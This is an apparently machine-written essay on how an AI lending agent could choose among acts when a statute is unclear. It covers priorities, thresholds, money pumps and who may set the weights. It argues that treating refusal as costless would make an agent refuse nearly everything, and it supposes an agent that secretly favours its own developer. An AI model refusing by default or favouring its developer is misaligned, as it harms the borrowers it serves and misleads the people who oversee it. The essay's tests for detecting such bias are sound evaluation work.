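Some results don't depend on the choice of priority. If the lender has an underwriter whose time costs nothing, referral dominates both other acts, so by the theorem it beats them under any ranking. Using her age and sending the decision on time always beats using it and sending the decision late.

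Ranking by priorities also avoids a problem with the expected total, which favoured leaving the woman unanswered unless the agent added a charge of about $10,000 for each breach. An agent designed to follow the law could instead put the chance that an act is unlawful ahead of any financial loss. That chance is 40% if the agent ignores her age, 60% if it uses her age and 100% if it leaves her unanswered. The agent would therefore ignore her age, and leaving her unanswered would rank last even if the agent assigned no dollar amount to a breach.

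The drawback is that nothing else then matters. If the chances were 49.9% and 50.1%, that difference would still make the agent ignore her age, however this affected the borrower, even though the difference is much smaller than the error in the agent's guess about what a court would decide.

### When a trivial gain decides

The main objection to strict priority is that no loss further down the list, however large, can outweigh the smallest gain at the top. If the borrower comes first and her expected loss from the loan is one cent, the agent uses her age to save her the cent and exposes the developer to a $2,000 expected fine. The lower priorities may also hardly ever matter, because two acts seldom have exactly the same expected loss under the top priority. In a rulebook with 200 rules, the first could decide almost every case.

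Still, some priorities seem strict. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a shopping robot with two rules. It must not leave the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and it must leave with everything. The first rule has priority, so no number of extra items justifies stealing one. The robot can use weights to trade rules against each other only when they have the same priority.

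Strict priority works there because the robot can fully obey the first rule in many ways, such as leaving with nothing or with only what it has paid for, and the second rule can be used to choose among them. The robot never has to choose between a 2% and a 3% chance of theft. When the top concern is a probability or a sum of money, as in the lending case, nearly every pair of acts differs on it, so the lower rules almost never affect the choice.

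One remedy is to set a level below which the top concern no longer counts. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. The rule's score is then:

max(risk − threshold, 0)

All acts at or below the threshold get zero, so they tie, and the next rule decides.

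In the worked example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The chance that one of them will step into the road is 0.1%, unless the car slows gently, which raises it to 1% because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross. The severity of a collision is measured as the square of the car's speed at impact.

| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Average severity | Worst severity | Other rules it breaks |
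|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slows gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Holds up traffic a little |
| Brakes to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | Holds up traffic, jolts passengers |
| Keeps its speed but moves over one metre | 0% | 0 | 0 | Leaves its lane |

Avoiding collisions comes first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Even with these priorities fixed, each of the four acts is right under some choice of measure and threshold. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. If it isn't, the car should stop, or move over if leaving its lane by a metre is acceptable. If the car measures risk by the worst severity and accepts anything up to 200, slowing gently can be best.

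In the lender's case, suppose the agent puts the borrower's losses first, ignoring any below $100, and the developer's second, with no threshold. If the borrower's expected loss from the loan is one cent, the agent treats it as zero and ignores her age to spare the developer. If it is $2,400, the agent uses her age. Both answers seem sensible, and the agent didn't need to decide how many of the developer's dollars equal one of hers.

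The same objection applies above the threshold. The agent ignores the borrower's age when her expected loss is $100 and uses her age when it is $101, so one dollar on her side outweighs $2,000 on the developer's. If one act would cost her $2,400 and another $2,399, the agent chooses the second, however much more it costs everyone else.

Ignoring small differences between acts might seem better than ignoring small losses. For example, the agent could treat the borrower's losses as equal whenever they are within $100 of each other, and then compare the developer's losses.

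| Act | Borrower's expected loss | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,000 |
| B | $80 | $2,000 |
| C | $160 | $1,000 |

The agent prefers B to A because the borrower's losses are close and the developer's loss is lower under B. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because the borrower's losses now differ by $160. The agent could therefore cycle among the three acts, as it did when the measures of caution voted. A fixed threshold avoids this because it scores each act independently of the others. With the threshold at $100, the order is B, A, C. Wongpiromsarn proves that risk-aware rulebooks never produce such a cycle.

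Strict priority is therefore easiest to defend when most available acts fully satisfy the top concern, or when someone can justify a threshold for it. In the lending case, all three concerns are expected losses, and the statute neither ranks them nor sets a threshold.

### From traffic rules to statutes

The mathematics applies beyond roads and ships, so any agent that can score its acts can separate the priorities the law supplies from those somebody added. Some laws do supply priorities. The collision regulations put safety above the other duties and let local authorities issue special rules that take precedence over the general ones. Similarly, the US medical privacy rules define the stricter law by how well it protects the patient.

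A ranking also gives people something definite to dispute. An agent that adds up losses can report only that $6,000 is less than $6,400, while one with priorities can report that it ignored the woman's age because it ranked the developer's fine above her loss. The lender, a regulator or the woman herself could object to that reason without checking any arithmetic.

Other features of the ship's case don't transfer as well to the lender's. The ship's two duties are both real and the only question is which one yields, whereas the lender's two readings contradict each other, so at most one of them is the law. Ranking Reading 1 above Reading 2 would treat a question about what the statute means as a question about which duty matters more. A court might later hold that Reading 1 never had any force. The agent should rank the concerns, such as the borrower's loss and the developer's fine, and account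 for the readings by how probable each one is.

The scores are also less reliable than a car's measurements of its speed and its distance from a line, because the lender's agent has to estimate what a court would decide, whether a regulator would act and whether the woman would fall behind on the loan. The refinement theorem assumes that the scores stay the same while the priorities change, but in unsettled law the scores often change too. If a court took Reading 4 seriously and held that sending an older applicant to an underwriter was itself a use of her age, referral would no longer have a profile of zeros. It could then rank below an act that it used to outrank, even though the priorities had not changed.

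Traffic law also leaves more room for justified breaches. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, notes that some traffic rules aren't absolute, so a driver may have to cross a line as the lesser evil to avoid an obstacle. The collision regulations expressly let ships depart from them to avoid immediate danger. The invented lending statute has no such clause. If the agent uses the woman's age because the agent ranks her interests first, and a court adopts Reading 1, the lender has broken the law and can't use its own list of priorities as a defence.

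## Choosing when no reading is safest

Suppose nobody has given the lender's agent any weights or priorities. It still has to answer the woman within thirty days, and the lender has nobody qualified to assess loans. If the agent uses her age, the expected losses are $4,000 for the lender, $2,000 for the developer and $0 for the borrower. If it ignores her age, they are $4,000, $0 and $2,400 respectively. Neither option dominates the other.

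### The best act and an act that nothing beats

Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Neither of the agent's two acts is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal. Using the woman's age and sending the decision late, with losses of (5, 2, 0), is not maximal, because using her age and sending it on time is better.

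Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of the attacks. Sen thinks that even if Ashraf reasons as well as anyone can, he may find neither outcome at least as good as the other. He could still be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria, so he can rule out the worse outcomes and reasonably choose either of the two that remain.

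An agent that insisted on finding the best act would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. Sen suggests that one stack probably was better and the donkey couldn't tell which, but eating from either was better than starving. The lender would make the same mistake if it let the thirty days run out while looking for the best act. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) also notes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that arguments like the one about the $100 saving need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

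Sen concedes that reasoning alone can't pick between maximal options. This matters to a lender with 1,000 similar applications. If the agent tossed a coin for each one, it would treat similar applicants differently for no reason. It would also use age in about 500 cases and ignore it in about 500, so the lender would break the law about 500 times whichever reading was correct. The agent should choose once and apply that choice to every similar case.

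### What the agent can do before choosing

Sen separates gaps in a ranking that more information could close from gaps that no amount of reasoning could close. Legal advice helps with the first kind, and the agent can work out what to ask. The developer's risk comes entirely from Reading 3, which treats the developer as "the operator of the system". Suppose a lawyer shows that Reading 3 is untenable, leaving Readings 1 and 2 with a 50% chance each. The losses become (5, 0, 0) for using the woman's age and (5, 0, 3) for ignoring it, so using her age dominates. If the lawyer had instead raised the chance of Reading 2 to 95%, the choice would be easier, but there would still be no safest act.

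O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question. Advice is easier to justify when the same question keeps coming up, since a $3,000 opinion is poor value for one application but costs $3 per application across 1,000. The lawyer also works for the lender, and may not consider the borrower's loss unless the agent asks about it. A court can still disagree with the lawyer's advice, and a mistake about the law is not usually a defence.

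The agent could ask the lender to choose, since the lender will have to answer for the decision, but this works badly if the lender has no view. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse a game in which a robot can act, defer to a human or do nothing, and learns what the human wants by observing her choices. They prove that the robot will always leave a fully rational human in charge. But someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will then treat her as less than rational. In that case, the robot stays under her supervision only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what she wants. The lender's agent should therefore accept "I can't rank these" as an answer, and shouldn't infer a weight from a single reply.

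Referring the case to a human goes further than asking, because the human makes the decision. Sen observes that people may care who makes a choice as well as what the choice is, and the woman might prefer a decision from someone she can question. Referral also complies with all three readings only if the human really decides. A manager who signed whatever the scoring system produced would probably not count as the decision-maker. This lender has nobody qualified to assess loans, so a manager who did decide might easily approve a loan the woman couldn't repay or refuse one she could.

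A reversible act lets the agent change course when a court settles the law. The lender could offer the woman a one-year loan that ends before she retires. Her income would not foreseeably fall during that year, so ignoring her age would comply with all three readings. But if the agent shortened her loan because she was 61, it would be using her age. To avoid this, the lender would have to offer one-year loans to everyone until the law was clear, and some customers would go elsewhere.

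A decision can also be reversible for one party and irreversible for another. The counselling service's agent can stay silent today and still warn the neighbour tomorrow, but nobody can undo an injury that happens overnight. The agent should record whether each party could recover from its loss, as well as whether the agent could change its mind.

Finally, the agent could choose an act and disclose the trade-off. It could tell the lender, for example, that ignoring the woman's age spares the developer an expected loss of $2,000 but leaves her with an expected loss of $2,400. This is quick, and it gives people something specific to object to. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, include clearly indicating potential conflicts among the duties that scholars have suggested for AI assistants. They also note that most people don't read the contracts they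 sign online, so a line in the terms and conditions would achieve little. Disclosure doesn't reduce anybody's loss, and telling the lender doesn't inform the borrower. It is most useful when the people affected learn of the trade-off early enough to respond.

### What refusing costs

Refusing can also lead to losses, though it looks cautious because the agent does nothing wrong itself. If nobody else takes over the application, the lender breaks the thirty-day rule. Suppose, as before, that this carries a one in ten chance of a $5,000 fine, and that the woman needs the loan to mend her roof, so waiting costs her an expected $1,000.

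| Act | Lender | Developer | Borrower | Chance that the act is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use her age | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 | 60% |
| Ignore her age | $4,000 | $0 | $2,400 | 40% |
| Refuse to decide | $500 | $0 | $1,000 | 100% |

If the agent compares only money, refusing dominates ignoring her age. But the agent also records the chance that each act is unlawful. With that included, none of the three acts dominates another, so there is no special reason to call refusing the safe one.

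If an agent's designers treated refusal as neutral, the agent would record zeros for it in every column. Refusing would then dominate every act that carried any risk, so the agent would refuse nearly everything. Refusal is sometimes the right choice, such as when a marketing email is arguably illegal and the company would lose only a few sales by not sending it. The agent can identify such cases by making the same comparison.

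Refusing can cause serious harm. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons, which could kill civilians if their targeting rules were too permissive, but could endanger the soldiers relying on them if they wrongly refused to engage a lawful target. Refusing can also be unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. Laws against indirect discrimination may forbid this even if nobody told the agent to consider sex.

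### Who may set the weights

The lender can decide how to weigh its own losses against each other. If it would rather pay a $50,000 fine than lose its licence for a month, the agent should follow that preference. The lender has a much weaker claim to decide how to weigh its fine against the borrower's loss, because the borrower would bear the result without having agreed to it.

A legislature has the strongest claim to decide how much weight each party's losses get, since it answers to borrowers, lenders and developers alike. Lawmakers can do this, as in the US medical privacy rules, which name the patient as the person to protect. But legislatures act slowly and can't foresee every conflict. A regulator can publish guidance sooner, for instance that lenders should put the borrower's losses first when the law is unclear. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too. A government department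 that lends money through an AI agent and also writes the guidance is setting the weight on its own losses.

A developer can make decisions more consistent by setting one weight for every lender that uses its agent, but it would then be deciding how much its own money counts. If it raised the weight on its own dollars from 1.1 to 1.3 times the weight on a borrower's, an agent that compared expected totals would switch from using the woman's age to ignoring it, and the developer would save an expected $2,000 per application. Over 1,000 applications, developers would gain an expected $2 million and borrowers would lose an expected $2.4 million. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules don't set this ratio.

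The law already has rules for people who must balance others' interests. Benthall and Shekman describe fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, who owe loyalty and care to the people they act for. When those people's interests conflict, a fiduciary has a duty of impartiality and must not let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance. This duty doesn't require equal treatment, and directors may change the weight they give to different groups of shareholders as circumstances change.

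A developer that followed this standard could give a borrower's dollar more weight than a company's because she is poorer, but it could not give its own fine more weight than an identical fine on the lender. The comparison is imperfect because impartiality protects beneficiaries, and the borrower is usually the lender's customer, not someone the lender owes loyalty. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems the law should treat as fiduciaries. Some participants in O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop suggested giving AI systems duties to a wider group, perhaps including the general public, which would include the borrower.

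The lender's expected loss is the same either way in this case, but a risk-averse lender would prefer to ignore the woman's age, at her expense, to avoid the larger fine. All three parties therefore have a stake in the weight. If no public body has set one, the lender could at least publish the weight its agent uses, so that borrowers and regulators can challenge it.

### Changing course halfway

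An agent can make a series of defensible choices and still end up with a worse option than the one it started with. Suppose it drafts a decision that uses the woman's age, with losses of (4, 2, 0). The day before the deadline, it deletes the draft and prepares a decision that ignores her age, with losses of (4, 0, 2.4). On the last day, it reconsiders using her age, which would now make the decision late and raise the losses to (5, 2, 0). These losses are incomparable with (4, 0, 2.4), so switching back is defensible, and the agent does so. Its final decision costs the lender $1,000 more than its first draft and is better for nobody.

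Philosophers call this sequence a money pump, because someone could make the agent pay to return to where it started. Some conclude that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a simpler remedy: the agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The lender's agent turned down (4, 2, 0), so it can't accept (5, 2, 0), and it sends the decision that ignores her age.

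The essay includes a proof that this rule never requires the agent to act against its own ranking. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If A beats B, the rule excludes B and leaves C. This would go against the agent's ranking only if B beat C. But then A would beat both B and C, and an agent that thought ahead wouldn't have turned A down.

The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance what choices it will face, and the lender's agent might not. Suppose the agent could have referred the case to an underwriter for $4,500, with losses of (4.5, 0, 0), but used the woman's age instead. Then the scoring system fails for a day and the underwriter goes on holiday. The agent must now choose between two late decisions, with losses of (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2.4). Referral would have been better than either, so the rule excludes both, and the woman gets no answer.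 The rule needs an exception for when it would exclude every remaining act that complies with at least one reading.

The remedy has other drawbacks. The agent has to record the options it has turned down and pass that record to any agent that takes over. Without it, a second agent could properly choose (5, 2, 0) on the last day, so the woman's result would depend on which agent handled her case. Each option the agent turns down also limits its later choices. After turning down enough options, it would behave as though it could rank almost every pair, and the ranking would depend on the order in which the options arose.

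Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the stricter view that rational agents must rank every pair of options. A cautious agent might avoid the first trap by refusing to switch, since switching could lead to (5, 2, 0) and staying could not. Gustafsson shows that someone can exploit this caution too. In a version of his argument with the lender's figures, the agent starts with (4, 2, 0) and receives up to four offers in a known order. Accepting an offer ends the sequence.

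| Offer | Losses | What the cautious agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.5, 2, 0) | Accept, because declining might lead to offer 2, which is worse |
| 2 | (5, 2, 0) | Either accept or decline |
| 3 | (4, 0, 2.4) | Accept, because declining might lead to offer 4, which is worse |
| 4 | (4.5, 0, 2.4) | Either accept or decline |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer and accepts the first one, although it could have kept (4, 2, 0) by declining all four. The rule about past refusals would prevent this, because an agent that had declined offer 3 would not accept offer 4, and one that had declined offer 1 would not accept offer 2. The agent could therefore safely decline the first offer.

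Gustafsson rules out this defence by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has already declined. That assumption seems less suitable for a lender than for a gambler, because a regulator who found both drafts in the file could reasonably ask why the lender sent the late one.

### A replacement instruction

A lender could replace "take the most restrictive reading" with something like this:

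1. For each act open to you, including doing nothing, record what the applicant, the company and the developer could each expect to lose, and the chance that the act is unlawful. Don't reduce any figure because a breach would be hard to detect.
2. Drop any act that another act dominates.
3. Drop any act that is more than 75% likely to be unlawful, unless that would leave none.
4. Of the acts that remain, choose the one with the lowest expected loss for the applicant, counting any loss below $100 as zero. If acts tie, compare the company's losses, and then the developer's.
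5. If step 4 decided the matter, send the figures to the head of lending before you act. If you have no reply by day 25, go ahead, and tell the applicant that the law is unsettled and how you chose.

In the lending case, step 3 rules out leaving the application unanswered. Under step 4 the agent uses the woman's age, because her expected loss is then zero instead of $2,400. If her expected loss from the loan were one cent, it would count as zero, and the lender's losses would break the tie. Step 1 leaves out the chance of detection, so the lender's expected loss would be $80,000 for using her age (40% of $200,000) and $8,000 for ignoring it (40% of $20,000), and the agent would ignore it. The agent doesn't need the rule about past refusals here, because step 4 ranks every pair of acts except exact ties.

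The 75% limit, the $100 threshold and the decision to put the applicant first come from the lender, not the statute. Someone who cares more about obeying the law might lower the limit to 50%, and the agent would then ignore the woman's age. Because the limit is written in the instruction, the lender would know which line to change. The instruction also depends on complete records. The figures so far leave out what the woman would lose if the lender refused her a loan she could have repaid. If that expected loss were $3,000, ignoring her age would be better for all three parties and less likely to be unlawful, so step 2 would rule out using her age. The agent could improve this estimate by asking about her pension and savings.

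Most companies won't need five steps for every legal question. A company that wants its agent to record meetings lawfully can tell the agent to get everyone's consent. That is clearer than any instruction about readings of the law, because someone has already compared them.

### Checking how an agent makes the choice

A buyer or regulator can test how an agent chooses without seeing its instructions. One test is to give the agent two versions of the lending case that differ only in who bears the fine under Reading 3. In one version the fine falls on the agent's developer, and in the other it falls on an unrelated software company of the same size. If the agent's choice changes, it is probably favouring its developer. Moving the fine to the borrower would be a poorer test, because a $200,000 fine would hurt her far more than it would hurt a company, so a different choice could be fair.

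A model's answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs to repeat each version many times. Suppose the agent ignores the woman's age in 70 out of 100 runs when its developer would pay, and in 50 out of 100 when the other company would. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33. With only 25 runs of each version, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

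There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests how changing only who is harmed or who is liable affects a language model's legal decisions, although one may exist. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies a related question, how human mock jurors reassign fault from generative AI systems. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) is closer in method. It tested five models by swapping the legal authority that a case depended on and checking whether the verdict changed. The models nearly always named the correct authority, but their verdicts didn't reliably depend on it. In one test on European human rights law, all five followed an inserted verdict more often than they changed their own verdict after a swap.

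Those results are tentative, since several confidence intervals spanned 20 points or more and most differences between the models could have been due to chance. The experiment also changed the legal authority, which changes the legal question, so a different verdict may be correct. Swapping bearers would have a similar problem, because a court might find it less plausible that "the operator" means one company than another. The tester can reduce this problem by telling the agent how likely each reading is. This also helps because models often disagree about what a rule means.

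A second test is to split Reading 2 into two versions, each with a 20% chance, that rest on different clauses but permit the same acts and make the same party liable. The loss profile stays the same, so the agent's choice should too. If the choice changes, the agent may be counting readings instead of considering how likely they are.

The tester can also look for cycles by offering the agent acts one after another, as in the sequence from (4, 2, 0) to (5, 2, 0). An agent that chooses differently between incomparable acts on different days hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but it has if it ends with an act worse than one it turned down.

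The last test compares the weights an agent claims to use with the weights its choices imply. The tester keeps the developer's expected loss at $2,000 and gradually raises the borrower's until the agent switches from ignoring her age to using it. An agent that weights their losses equally should switch when hers passes $2,000. If it switches at $3,000, it is giving the developer's losses 1.5 times the weight of hers. An agent that puts the developer first will not switch, however large her loss becomes.

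The implied weights may fall on a factor that the instructions never mentioned. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how people and language models judge whether someone was careless in failing to take a precaution. Human jurors cared much more about how common the precaution was than about its cost or how well it would have worked, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness matter more. The language models had the same tendency. So a lender might tell its agent to weigh expected losses, and the agent might copy other lenders instead. The tester could check for this by keeping every loss the same and changing only how many other lenders use age.
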